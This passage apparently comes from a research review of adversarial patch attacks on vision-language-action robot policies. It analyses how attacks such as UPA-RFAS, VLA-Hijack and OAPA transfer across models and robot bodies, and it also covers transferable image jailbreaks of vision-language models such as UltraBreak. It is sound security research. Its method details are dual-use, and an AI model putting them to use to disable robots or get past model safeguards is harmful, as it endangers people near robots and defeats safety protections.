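When a TMA patch held the rotation around one axis at zero, the average failure rate was 67.6%, compared with more than 99% when it held movement along any of the three position axes at zero. Picking up a bowl may not require that rotation, so the robot can still finish its task even when the attacker gets exactly the movement they chose.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* shows more visible control of a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers put a printed patch in the camera's view, the arm moved to the target action and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

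ADVLA and EDPA aren't designed to make the robot perform a chosen movement, and their results don't show that an attacker could do so through the projected tokens. On VLMs, disrupting an answer is much easier than controlling it. In *VisInject*, 66.4% of 6,615 answers changed substantially under attack, but only 50 contained anything related to the attacker's target, and two contained the intended text word for word. The seven numbers in a robot's action might be easier to control than a sentence.

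VLA-Hijack, by Fu and colleagues, comes closer to injecting chosen content. It suppresses the visual features of the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm, so that the policy plans its movements from the wrong place. However, Fu and colleagues too measure success by whether the task fails, not by whether the robot moves as though its arm were where the patch is.

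## Why some attacks transfer from one policy to another

Image attacks on robot policies usually work best when the attacker has the target policy's weights. A company with a private policy has little reason to publish its weights, so a realistic attacker needs a patch that transfers from a public surrogate to the target.

Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four situations, which differ in how much the surrogate and the victim have in common.

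| Kind of transfer | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across tasks | The model's weights | Instructions, objects and scenes |
| Across fine-tuned versions | The base model | Fine-tuning data or method, and therefore the weights |
| Across architectures | Sometimes only the benchmark | Encoder, language model or action head, often all three |
| From an ancestor model | The public VLM that the victim's developers started from | Everything that robot training changed, including the output |

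OpenVLA-OFT is a borderline case because it has a new action head but inherits its encoder, projector and language model from OpenVLA. It is best treated as a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

A single test can mix transfer across tasks with transfer across model weights. Lu and colleagues built a patch on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long and tested it on all four LIBERO suites. Average success fell from 76.5% to 0.5%. The 76.5% figure is the average OpenVLA reaches with a separately fine-tuned model for each suite, so three of the four results probably involve new weights as well as new tasks.

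### The linear map behind UPA-RFAS

Lu and colleagues presented UPA-RFAS (Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics) at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The attack needs only one surrogate model and is designed to make the robot fail, where any failure counts. Its theory concerns the projected visual tokens, which are the combined output of the vision encoder and projector.

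Write the surrogate's features for an image x as a row of numbers, f_s(x), and the victim's as f_t(x). Lu and colleagues assume that one is nearly a linear function of the other:

f_t(x) = f_s(x)A + e(x)

Here A is a fixed matrix and e(x) is the part that the linear map misses. Now add a patch to the image. If Δs and Δt are the resulting shifts in the surrogate's and victim's features, and Δe is the change in the missed part, subtracting the equation for the clean image gives

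Δt = ΔsA + Δe

The matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. Its smallest singular value, σ_min, is the stretch factor in the direction it shrinks most, so ΔsA is at least σ_min times as long as Δs. The residual Δe can cancel at most its own length. If that length never exceeds ε, then

|Δt| ≥ σ_min|Δs| − ε

Suppose the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 4 and ε is 0.5. If σ_min is 0.5, the victim's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5. If σ_min is 0.05, the lower bound is −0.3, which is uninformative because a length can't be negative.

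Lu and colleagues report an R² of about 0.654, so the best linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the target model's features. They don't report σ_min or say which two models they compared. They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the two sets of features rise and fall together. The highest correlations were close to 1. They conclude that the models share a low-dimensional subspace.

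A shared subspace is a good reason to expect some transfer, but it weakens the bound. If two models agree perfectly along 100 of 4,096 directions and are unrelated along the rest, the best linear map between them preserves those 100 and sends the other 3,996 to roughly zero. Its largest singular values are well above zero, but σ_min, the smallest of all 4,096, is close to zero.

PaliGemma, the backbone of pi-0, uses token vectors of 2,048 numbers, half as many as OpenVLA's. Any linear map from OpenVLA's tokens to pi-0's must therefore send at least 2,048 linearly independent directions to zero.

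The bound would be more useful if it covered only shifts inside the shared subspace, where the smallest stretch factor might be large. Lu and colleagues argue that patches that move the surrogate's features within this subspace tend to move the victim's too. However, finding the subspace requires the victim's features, which the attacker doesn't have. The attack's objective uses only the surrogate, in the hope that directions shared across many images are also shared across models.

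The bound has two other gaps. R² measures how well the map predicts features in general, but ε depends on how much the prediction error changes when a patch appears. Even a guaranteed shift in the tokens may leave the robot's movement unchanged. The bound is a reasonable motivation for the attack, but it doesn't show when the attack will succeed.

### UPA-RFAS in simulation

UPA-RFAS mainly optimises a patch to move the surrogate's projected tokens away from their clean values, in both size and direction. Lu and colleagues add three things to improve transfer. The first is a faint change to each training image that weakens the patch's effect during optimisation, so the patch has to rely on features that still work despite the change. This imitates an adversarially trained surrogate, because attacks built on such models transfer better between image classifiers. The second is a term that draws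 attention from the instruction's words to the patch, wherever the patch appears. The third makes the patch's tokens more similar to words such as "put" and "left", and less similar to the robot's actual instruction.

The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 trials per suite. The surrogate was again the LIBERO-Long version of OpenVLA. The earlier attacks, including UADA, are from Wang and colleagues.

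| Victim | No patch | Best earlier attack | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| Pi-0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |

The patch nearly disabled one fine-tuned relative of OpenVLA and had little effect on pi-0. Judging by the middle row, a shared base model doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. All the OpenVLA-OFT models have the same base, but of the four fine-tuned separately, the one for LIBERO-Long fell to 3% while the others kept between 43% and 66%. The LIBERO-Long model was trained on the same suite as the surrogate. The training data for the all-suite model also included those demonstrations, which may be why it did so badly on every suite. Shared training data may not be the only reason, because longer tasks also give the robot more chances to fail.

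The results for pi-0 do not clearly show transfer across architectures. The standard error of each average is roughly two points, so chance could account for UPA-RFAS's 2.5-point advantage over the best earlier attack. The comparison also has no random-patch control. In Xu and colleagues' tests, random noise alone lowered pi-0's success rate by 4.7 points, not much less than the six-point drop here.

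Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version on the separately fine-tuned models, using patches trained on real-robot images. Task success was 61.5% under the full attack and 85.75% without the terms that move the projected tokens. Removing any one of the three additions raised success by at most two points over the full attack, so most of the effect seems to come from moving the tokens. Oddly, limiting the last addition to action words (71.25% success) or direction words (75%) weakened the attack more than removing that addition (63.5%).

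### Attacking a policy through its public ancestor

Pang and colleagues studied an attacker who has no VLA to work with but knows which public VLM the victim's developers started from and has a public set of robot images with instructions. If robot training leaves most of the VLM's visual representation intact, a patch that disrupts the VLM should also disrupt VLAs built from it.

The joint attack has two objectives. It first scrambles the projected visual tokens, making each one hard to match with its clean version and turning it away from that version's direction. Once the tokens have moved far enough, the attack also targets a middle layer of the language model. It measures how strongly the visual tokens there point towards vocabulary entries for the relevant objects, attributes and spatial relations, and tries to reduce that alignment.

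The patch covers 5% of the image and appears in a random place in each trial. Pang and colleagues tested OpenVLA and UniVLA, which are both based on Prismatic, and pi-0.5, which is based on PaliGemma.

| Victim | No patch | Random noise patch | Patch built on the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.75% | 48.98% | 33.20% |
| UniVLA | 93.08% | 67.55% | 45.95% |
| Pi-0.5 | 96.60% | 94.60% | 93.60% |

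For OpenVLA and UniVLA, random noise produces more than half of the total drop. A plain grey patch hurts OpenVLA about as much as noise does, so much of the damage probably comes from covering part of the scene. The optimised pattern adds 16 points to the drop on OpenVLA and 22 on UniVLA, which is still substantial for an attacker with no access to either policy.

The attacker doesn't need images of the victim's tasks. Patches optimised on BridgeData V2 left success at 32.9% for OpenVLA and 46.85% for UniVLA, almost the same as patches optimised on LIBERO. Only the images changed, so the patches transfer across tasks as well as from the ancestor.

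Pang and colleagues also compared OpenVLA's actions on the same frames with and without a patch. They scored similarity as e^(−d), where d is the average distance between the two actions. The score was 0.48 with the optimised patch and 0.52 with random noise, so d was about 12% larger with the optimised patch. Yet on the same suite, LIBERO-Spatial, the robot completed 39.0% of tasks with the optimised patch and 66.2% with noise. Modest differences in each frame can evidently add up to a large difference over a whole trial.

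The attack depends on building the patch on the right ancestor model. A patch built on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's Llama 2 backbone but has a different encoder, left OpenVLA's task success rate at 43.78%. One built on PaliGemma left it at 48.73%, making it no more effective than noise. Pang and colleagues conclude that a shared language backbone isn't enough. A related encoder doesn't seem to be enough either, because PaliGemma's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which is one of OpenVLA's two encoders. The projector may matter as well, but these models differ in too many ways to tell.

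Even attacks built on PaliGemma, the model pi-0.5 was trained from, barely transferred to pi-0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they didn't test separately. Pi-0.5's training changed many of PaliGemma's weights, so its representation may have moved too far from the original. Its action expert also generates each movement over many denoising steps, which may smooth out the disturbance.

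One of their comparisons complicates this account. A UADA patch built on OpenVLA, which isn't an ancestor of pi-0.5, cut pi-0.5's success to 87.7%, or 82.9% when built with BridgeData images. UADA targets the action output, whereas the ancestor patches target visual and semantic features. OpenVLA, which outputs actions, was a more useful surrogate for attacking pi-0.5 than pi-0.5's actual ancestor, which outputs text.

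### OAPA and the importance of placement

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved the objective to the last hidden tokens of the action expert, just before the model turns them into movements. One version of their Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) maximises the size of the change the patch causes in these tokens, relative to their original size. The other maximises the angle between the tokens with and without the patch. Neither version specifies a wrong movement, so a single patch can be optimised over tasks that require different actions.

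The surrogate is FastWAM, a world action model, meaning a policy that both generates actions and predicts how the scene will change. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are of the same general type, while OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0 are VLAs. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 400 trials for each number.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | OAPA, size | OAPA, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
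| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 35.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 81.00% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 74.50% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 66.25% | 49.25% | 50.00% |
| Pi-0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 49.00% | 24.25% | 26.00% |

OAPA cut pi-0's success rate from 93% to about 25%, whereas UPA-RFAS cut it only from 92% to 86% in the paper by Lu and colleagues. These figures don't show how much better OAPA is, because the two tests differ in at least three ways besides the attack.

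Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA as their surrogate and put their patch where it wouldn't hide any objects. Liu and colleagues used a different surrogate and put their patch on the surface directly beneath the first movable object the robot has to handle. UPA-RFAS pastes a transformed patch onto the camera image, whereas OAPA's patch is a 25-centimetre square in the simulated scene, so it has the correct perspective in both the main and the wrist camera, and objects in front of it hide it.

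The results in the table depend heavily on this setup. When Liu and colleagues adapted UPA-RFAS to FastWAM and placed the patch under the target object, the patch cut pi-0's success to 49%, below the original 86%. Even a random patch in the same place left pi-0 at 76.25%.

Liu and colleagues also moved the patch to three fixed positions on the table. With the version that maximises size, pi-0 succeeded in 72.75% of trials with the patch at the lower left, 50% in the centre and 77% at the lower right, compared with 24.25% under the object. At the two corners, the optimised patch was at most slightly more effective than random noise under the object. Placing the patch under the object may work better partly because the wrist camera captures it from close up as the gripper reaches for the object.

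Comparing the table's columns is the fairest test of the two objectives, because the surrogate, placement and rendering are the same. OAPA outperformed UPA-RFAS on every victim, by 16 to 44 points. This suggests that moving the last action tokens transfers better than moving the projected visual tokens, at least from FastWAM, but the two attacks also differ in other parts of their objectives. Poor implementation of the older attack seems less likely than usual to explain the gap, since Hui Lu and Yi Yu co-wrote both papers.

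OAPA also casts doubt on whether an iterative action head protects pi-0.5. Pi-0 generates its movements in a similar way, and OAPA disabled it more often than any other policy. Denoising might remove a disturbance to a single step, but the action expert depends on the same corrupted image at every step. Pi-0.5 may still be more robust for another reason, such as its broader training, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

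The patches transferred less evenly across tasks than the averages indicate. Liu and colleagues optimised them only on LIBERO-Long, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 12% of trials with the size version and 10% with the angle version. On LIBERO-Spatial, it succeeded in 79% and 80% respectively, not much below the 88% with a random patch.

Moving the patch also lets the attacker choose which object the robot will fail to handle, though not how the robot moves. In six LIBERO-Long tasks with two movable targets, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second target instead of the first. The robots completed at most 3.3% of these tasks, but handled the first object correctly in 87% to 90% of the failed trials. Liu and colleagues don't report how often a random patch in the same place would have caused the same failure.

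### Image jailbreaks between VLMs

Image jailbreaks have transferred much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make VLMs give harmful answers that would be useful to someone who asked for them. They studied more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from the Prismatic family, to which OpenVLA's ancestor belongs.

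Each image jailbroke the VLM it was built to attack but had little or no effect on the others. Sharing a vision encoder or language model made no apparent difference. An image built to attack eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between near-copies. They took VLMs with the same encoder, language model and initial connector weights, and gave some of them more training data. An image built on the original model raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. Training the same model for longer also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack.

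A VLM's projection layer and language model can be trained together from the start (one-stage training), or the projection layer can be trained alone first and then both together (two-stage training). Jailbreaks built on a one-stage model didn't transfer at all to its two-stage version, even when the attackers used eight closely related models as surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way visual features enter the language model is critical to transfer. That is plausible, but a projection layer with a different starting point also leads the language model to learn differently in the second stage, so the final models differ in more than their projection layers.

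Transfer became strong when the attackers used eight near-copies of a victim that had also gone through one-stage training, but an outsider would rarely have such copies. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the attacker too much freedom. Their images have about 10 to the power of two million possible values, compared with at most about 10¹⁰⁰ for a typical text attack, so the attacker can easily find a pattern that works on eight models at once but not on a ninth. They suggested that constraining the image might help, and said they weren't claiming that transferable attacks are impossible.

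*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UltraBreak, which optimises one image on one surrogate model. It randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Under these constraints, the image develops patterns that look a little like letters. Cui and colleagues argue that these patterns transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in images.

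UltraBreak also relaxes the target. Earlier attacks reward one exact sequence of words, although many other answers would serve the attacker as well. According to Cui and colleagues, requiring exact wording makes the optimisation erratic and produces images that fit only the surrogate. UltraBreak instead compares the model's likely next words with the target answer by meaning. On SafeBench, one of three sets of harmful requests, this change raised average compliance on unseen models from 55.80% to 71.83%.

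The attack also uses a text template containing a request to comply, so compliance alone doesn't show what the image adds. The next table shows compliance with AdvBench requests for four models that Cui and colleagues didn't use as the surrogate.

| Input | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.92% | 0.00% | 2.12% | 21.35% |
| Text template only | 10.38% | 0.38% | 2.12% | 91.15% |
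| Template and image | 71.92% | 35.77% | 30.00% | 92.88% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounts for almost all of the attack's effect. The image clearly matters on the other three models, but only GLM-4.1V comes from a different model family than the surrogate, Qwen2-VL, so its result is the best evidence of transfer across architectures.

The result for closed models is weaker. Average compliance rose from 20% to 32.26% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, which are small, older models. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test and don't report the effect of the text alone.

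UltraBreak follows the earlier study's advice and is consistent with its findings. Unconstrained images optimised for exact answers still transfer badly. In tests by Cui and colleagues, unseen models' average compliance on SafeBench was 41.46% with Qi and colleagues' image attack and 40.57% without an attack.

### Why failure may transfer more easily

Degrading a model's understanding of the image can be enough to make a robot fail, because a robot can fail in many ways. The same degradation may spoil a jailbreak, which needs an answer that is coherent, harmful and relevant to the request.

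In the linear picture behind UPA-RFAS, suppose a patch shifts the surrogate's tokens by 4 in the direction that produces the attacker's chosen output. The victim's tokens also shift by 4, but the cosine similarity between that shift and the direction needed there is only 0.3. This may be enough for an attacker who wants the policy to fail, because the shift is as large as before. An attacker who wants the chosen output gets a useful shift of only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, along with an error of about 3.8 in other directions. The bound on the victim's shift applies only to its length, so even a large σ_min does not guarantee control.

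Repeated decisions widen the gap between how easily an attacker can make a robot fail and how easily they can control its movements. If a patch has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible mistake at each of 200 steps, the robot completes its task only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. An attacker who needs a chosen movement at every one of those steps, and gets it 99% of the time, also succeeds only 13% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since real policies can recover from some mistakes and errors in neighbouring frames aren't independent.

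UltraBreak fits this explanation, since accepting more answers as a success improved transfer. But attacks that only aim to cause failure don't always transfer easily, as the weak results on pi-0 and pi-0.5 show. The robot and chatbot studies also differ in their models, images and measures of success, so comparing their percentages can't show that the attacker's goal explains the difference in transfer.

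A direct test would compare two patches of the same size and placement, built on the same surrogate, one to cause any failure and the other to keep the gripper open. Researchers would try both on the same set of victims, which would range from similar to the surrogate to very different, and measure how much more each patch produces its intended effect than a random patch does. Lu and colleagues came close when they included Wang and colleagues' targeted attack in their transfer tests, but they recorded only whether the task succeeded, not whether any victim made the movement the attacker had chosen.

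## Whether attacks transfer from one robot body to another

Cross-embodiment transfer, in the strict sense, means that an attack also works unchanged on a robot with a different body, while the policy and the scene stay as similar as possible. A patch that disables two policies on the same arm shows only transfer between models. The policy can't stay identical across bodies, since a humanoid needs different commands from a tabletop arm, but both robots can use the same vision encoder, projector and language model.

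By this definition, tests run only in LIBERO can't show cross-embodiment transfer, because every policy there controls the same simulated Franka Panda. This includes the test in which Liu and colleagues disrupted five policies with a single patch. Nobody seems to have published a test of one image attack that changes only the robot body, whether from one arm to another or from an arm to a humanoid or a mobile robot. The nearest evidence comes from patches built with images of one arm and tested on policies that control another.

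### The disturbance and the movement

A patch may disturb the projected tokens on two robots without making the robots move in the same way, because each robot turns the model's output into motion differently.

The same wrong token can produce different movements on different robots, because OpenVLA scales its output to the range of movement in each robot's own training data. In an invented example, a patch makes OpenVLA output the middle of its scale for sideways movement. If a robot's training movements ranged from −2 to 2 centimetres, its gripper would not move sideways. If they ranged from −1 to 5 centimetres, the gripper would move 2 centimetres sideways at each step, or 12 centimetres a second at six steps a second.

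The two arms also need different joint rotations to move their grippers the same distance, and one may be unable to reach the position. So an attacker who wants a particular movement needs the two bodies to match in action format, scale and reach. This match matters less to an attacker who only wants the task to fail. Even where the linear-map bound behind UPA-RFAS applies, it covers only the disturbance to the tokens.

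### The shared-backbone argument

Wedd (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Adversarial Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, makes the case that attacks should transfer between bodies. It is a working paper from Failure-First, a project that tests AI systems with adversarial scenarios. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots with different bodies use the same backbone.
2. The attack acts on the backbone.
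3. The attack therefore works on every body that uses it.

Wedd's main analogy is with skills, which can transfer from one robot body to another. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can learn a task on the ALOHA arms and carry it out on the Apollo humanoid without further training. Wedd argues that vulnerabilities should transfer too. The attacker wouldn't have to work out how the new robot's joints move, because the robot's own action head would do that.

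The paper states that it relies on existing literature and not on its own experiments. That literature hasn't tested transfer between robot bodies either. For example, Wedd cites text attacks that transferred between versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on different LIBERO suites, but those versions all control the same robot, a Panda.

Many designs use the same backbone for different robots, but developers often fine-tune it for each body. It is unclear how much this fine-tuning affects transfer. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed OpenVLA-OFT's encoder, projector and language model far less than its action head, which favours transfer. But small changes to the weights can still weaken an attack. Xu and colleagues' patches caused less than half as many failures in OpenVLA-OFT when they were built on the base model.

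An attack on the backbone also has to pass through the robot's cameras, which usually differ from one body to another. *Physical AI* points out that the position of the sensors and the shape of the body determine what a robot can observe. A patch may look smaller and more slanted to a humanoid looking down from head height than to a camera beside the table, or the humanoid's hands may cover it.

Lu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with patches of different sizes. It succeeded in 79.75% of trials when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5% and 20.75% at 10%. A patch's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera, so moving the camera about 29% farther away would reduce a 5% patch to 3%. Lu and colleagues did not vary the camera, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of a new one.

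Even if the attack disturbs the shared backbone, the disturbance still has to cause a failure on the new body. The action head can amplify the disturbance or be unaffected by it. Wedd accepts part of this point and doesn't expect an attack on the action tokens of a six-jointed arm to transfer smoothly to a hand with 20 joints. Wedd expects better transfer for pi-0, arguing that its backbone passes a written action such as "grasp the red object" to the action expert. But pi-0's action expert works from the backbone's internal state, so a disturbance there may just produce a bad movement rather than a coherent wrong goal. Wedd's argument fits chat-model planners like those in BadRobot better, since a harmful plan written in words could make sense for several bodies.

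Measured joint positions don't seem to be enough on their own to protect a policy, even though they give it the arm's position independently of the image. Pi-0 receives the joint state, yet *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports that a VLA-Hijack patch cut its average success in LIBERO from 92% to about 21%. The paper's defence explicitly compares the image with the robot state, which pi-0 apparently doesn't learn to do reliably by itself.

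Wedd's further claim that the backbone doesn't "know" whether it is attached to a drone or an arm is doubtful for a policy trained on several robots. The correct movement depends on where the gripper is, and OpenVLA, which has no robot-state input, can infer the gripper's position only from the image. Its backbone therefore has to represent something about the body. If attacks work by corrupting that part of the representation, they may depend on the body even though they act on shared weights.

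### From images of a WidowX to a simulated Panda

In the closest tests so far of transfer between robot bodies, three groups built adversarial patches with BridgeData V2 images, which show a real WidowX arm, and tested them on LIBERO's simulated Panda arm.

Lu and colleagues built a UPA-RFAS patch using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData images. The patch reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, the version trained on all four LIBERO suites, from 98.25% to 40.25%. Random noise probably accounts for only a small part of this drop, since it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 12 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' tests.

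This test changed the arm, but it also changed the dataset, the tasks, the camera and the model's weights, and it replaced real images with simulated ones. If the patch had failed, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Lu and colleagues also didn't run the same patch on a WidowX, so we know that it works on a simulated Panda but not how much of its effect was lost in the transfer.

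The surrogate, OpenVLA, was trained on data from many robots, so a patch built with WidowX images still has to fool a network that has also learned to control other arms. This helps a real attacker, who can download OpenVLA, but the result may not hold for a surrogate trained on only one robot body.

Comparing these patches with ones built from LIBERO images gives a better estimate of the effect of the change. The next table shows this comparison as average success over the four LIBERO suites. Pang and colleagues built the ancestor patches on a public VLM, and the VLA-Hijack patches are from Fu and colleagues. UniVLA and CronusVLA are two other policies, and CronusVLA uses several frames at once.

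| Attack | Victim | No patch | Patch from LIBERO images | Patch from BridgeData images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| UPA-RFAS | Pi-0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Ancestor patch | OpenVLA | 68.75% | 33.2% | 32.9% |
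| Ancestor patch | UniVLA | 93.1% | 45.95% | 46.85% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| VLA-Hijack | UniVLA | 95.0% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | CronusVLA | 91.8% | 79.0% | 82.2% |

The source of the images made a large difference only for OpenVLA-OFT. In the other rows it changed the result by little more than three points, sometimes in the attacker's favour. Some of these small differences are uninformative, because Pi-0 and CronusVLA resisted both kinds of patch fairly well and OpenVLA failed nearly every time under both UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack. But the results for UniVLA, and for the ancestor patches on OpenVLA, could have differed much more than they did, so an attacker apparently doesn't always need pictures of the victim's arm.

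Pang and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest of the three because they changed only the images. The other two groups also switched from a surrogate fine-tuned on LIBERO to the original OpenVLA. That switch might explain why UPA-RFAS lost so much of its effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained on some of the same LIBERO demonstrations as the fine-tuned surrogate.

Lu and colleagues instead attribute the loss to real scenes having more clutter, blur and distortion than simulated ones, and to a real robot's smooth trajectories and mechanical redundancy, which can partly compensate for wrong decisions. The point about clutter is plausible, but the mechanical explanation can't account for the numbers in the table because every victim model there ran in simulation. They don't discuss the change of robot arm as a possible cause.

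### How VLA-Hijack displaces the arm

VLA-Hijack tries to make a policy lose track of its real arm and accept the patch in its place. To hide the real arm, the attacker minimises a weighted average of the similarity between clean and attacked features:

Σₖ wₖ cos(zₖ, z′ₖ) / Σₖ wₖ

Here zₖ is the clean feature vector at place k in the image, and z′ₖ is the vector at the same place with the patch present. The weight wₖ is larger where the vision encoder's attention is higher, and Fu and colleagues take these places to be mainly on the robot arm. The attacker also makes the patch's own features resemble an arm's, alternating between two targets: the embeddings of words such as "robot" and "claw", and the average visual features of the arm in clean images. When the images come from BridgeData, this arm is a WidowX, although the attacked models control a Panda.

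Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.64% for patches built with LIBERO images and 63.68% for patches built with BridgeData images. The second average is higher only because it includes a twelfth victim, a version of OpenVLA that failed every time. That model was excluded from the first average because it was the surrogate. Over the same 11 victims, the BridgeData patches averaged 60.4%. Without any patch, the 12 victims failed in 13% of trials.

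The policies behind these averages also differed widely. With BridgeData patches, the failure rate was 99.8% for OpenVLA, 73.5% for UniVLA and 17.8% for CronusVLA. CronusVLA's rate was only about eight points higher than with random noise. UniVLA's failure rate ranged from 17.8% on LIBERO-Goal to 100% on LIBERO-Object. OpenVLA and UniVLA share an ancestor, so transfer between them is less surprising than the term "cross-architecture" suggests.

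VLA-Hijack's advantage over earlier attacks is hard to judge. In Fu and colleagues' tests with BridgeData images, the best of the older attacks caused only 21% failures on average. But they found that OpenVLA failed in about 36% of trials under a UADA patch, while Lu and colleagues report failure in every trial for what should be nearly the same test. Fu and colleagues may not have optimised the older attacks for long enough. One version of UADA caused only 38.8% failures even on the model it was built on, although Wang and colleagues had reported almost 100%.

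### Is an arm-like pattern a strength or a weakness?

Wang and colleagues' patches contain arm-like patterns, and two other groups disagree about whether these patterns help attacks transfer. Fu and colleagues think they show that every VLA has learned what a robot arm looks like, so a patch that exploits this should work on many policies. Lu and colleagues see them as overfitting to the surrogate's robot body, which makes transfer harder. They present UPA-RFAS as an improvement partly because its patches don't imitate objects.

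The vision encoder seems to respond to adversarial patches as if they looked like a gripper, though they may not look like one to a person. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* found that UPA-RFAS patches, like UADA patches, add robot-like features where they appear. Adding a second, ordinary-looking robot arm to the scene cut OpenVLA's average success from 68% to 4% and pi-0's from 92% to 45%, while UPA-RFAS left pi-0 at 76%. When the researchers forced a UADA patch to leave the real arm's features intact, it became about as weak as random noise.

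Confusion about the arm probably contributes to these attacks, but it's less clear that imitating an arm makes them transfer. Fu and colleagues also tested a plain picture of an arm as a patch, and they cite the results as support for their view. The picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 50%, compared with 32% for random noise. For UniVLA, however, the two rates were 10.3% and 6.9%, and for CronusVLA they were 10.0% and 9.6%. If all three policies relied on the same representation of an arm, the picture should have had more effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA.

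VLA-Hijack may succeed largely because it hides the real arm. Without that part of the objective, the failure rates it caused on UniVLA dropped to nearly those of the baseline. Hiding the arm also disturbs features elsewhere in the image. In the retest, VLA-Hijack changed features across most of the image, whereas a UADA patch mainly changed those around itself. A patch that corrupts the whole image could transfer without the policy misidentifying it as an arm.

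The two views can also both be correct. A policy trained on many similar arms could learn a general feature for "robot arm", which would let an arm-like patch transfer from a WidowX to a Panda. The same patch might still be overfitted to arms like these and fail on a humanoid that sees two hands from above, or on a wheeled robot with no arm in view.

### Tests on real robots

Lu and colleagues tried their patch on a real robot three times in each of three tasks, and the robot failed all nine trials. They call this test qualitative. They show runs without the patch but give no success rate for them, and they don't name the arm. Nine trials are also too few for a precise estimate. If the robot's true success rate under attack were 28%, it would still fail nine times in a row about 5% of the time.

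The paper on the consistency defence includes a better-controlled experiment. A WidowX AI arm running OpenVLA had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and 5 of 20 with it. The patch came from UPA, an attack by Wang and colleagues that targets the direction of the gripper's movement.

Other groups have disrupted a UR10e and a Franka arm. These trials show that patches can work on several kinds of real arm. But each group used its own patch, policy and scene, so the trials don't show that the same patch works on more than one kind of arm.

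### An experiment with two bodies

Wedd proposes building an attack on a simulated Panda and then trying it on a simulated humanoid with 20 joints that uses the same backbone weights but a different action expert. Later tests would use printed patches and real robots. Wedd rightly rules out optimising the attack further for the new body. However, a failed attack would be hard to interpret, because the action expert and probably the cameras would change along with the body. Wedd also wants to start with an attack that makes the Panda carry out a chosen malicious goal more than 90% of the time, and no published image attack on a VLA seems to come close to that.

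A smaller experiment would use two simulated arms, a Panda and a WidowX. Researchers would train one policy on demonstrations of both arms doing the same tasks, with the same camera, table, objects and action format. After checking that the policy performs about equally well on both arms, they would build one patch from images of the Panda and another from images of the WidowX. They would then test both patches on both arms, along with random noise of the same size in the same place.

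For each arm, the share of the attack's effect that transfers would be

(F_other − F_noise) / (F_own − F_noise)

where F_own is the failure rate with the patch built for that arm, F_other the rate with the patch built for the other arm, and F_noise the rate with noise. If these rates were 80%, 50% and 20%, half of the effect would have transferred. The patches should be weak enough that F_own stays well below 100%, since otherwise a large loss of strength might not show up in the failure rate. With 400 trials per condition, the standard error of each rate would be at most 2.5 points.

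The researchers should also record how far the projected tokens shift and measure where the gripper goes in centimetres instead of action tokens. If the tokens shifted equally on both arms but the grippers moved differently, the disturbance to the tokens would have transferred but the resulting movement would not have.

In simulation, researchers can also test the disagreement about arm-like patterns directly by giving the Panda the appearance of a WidowX without changing its joints. If a Panda-like patch stopped working after this change, Lu and colleagues would be right that such patterns overfit to one body. If it kept working, that would support a general arm feature, provided the patch also worked better than an equally disruptive one that doesn't resemble an arm.

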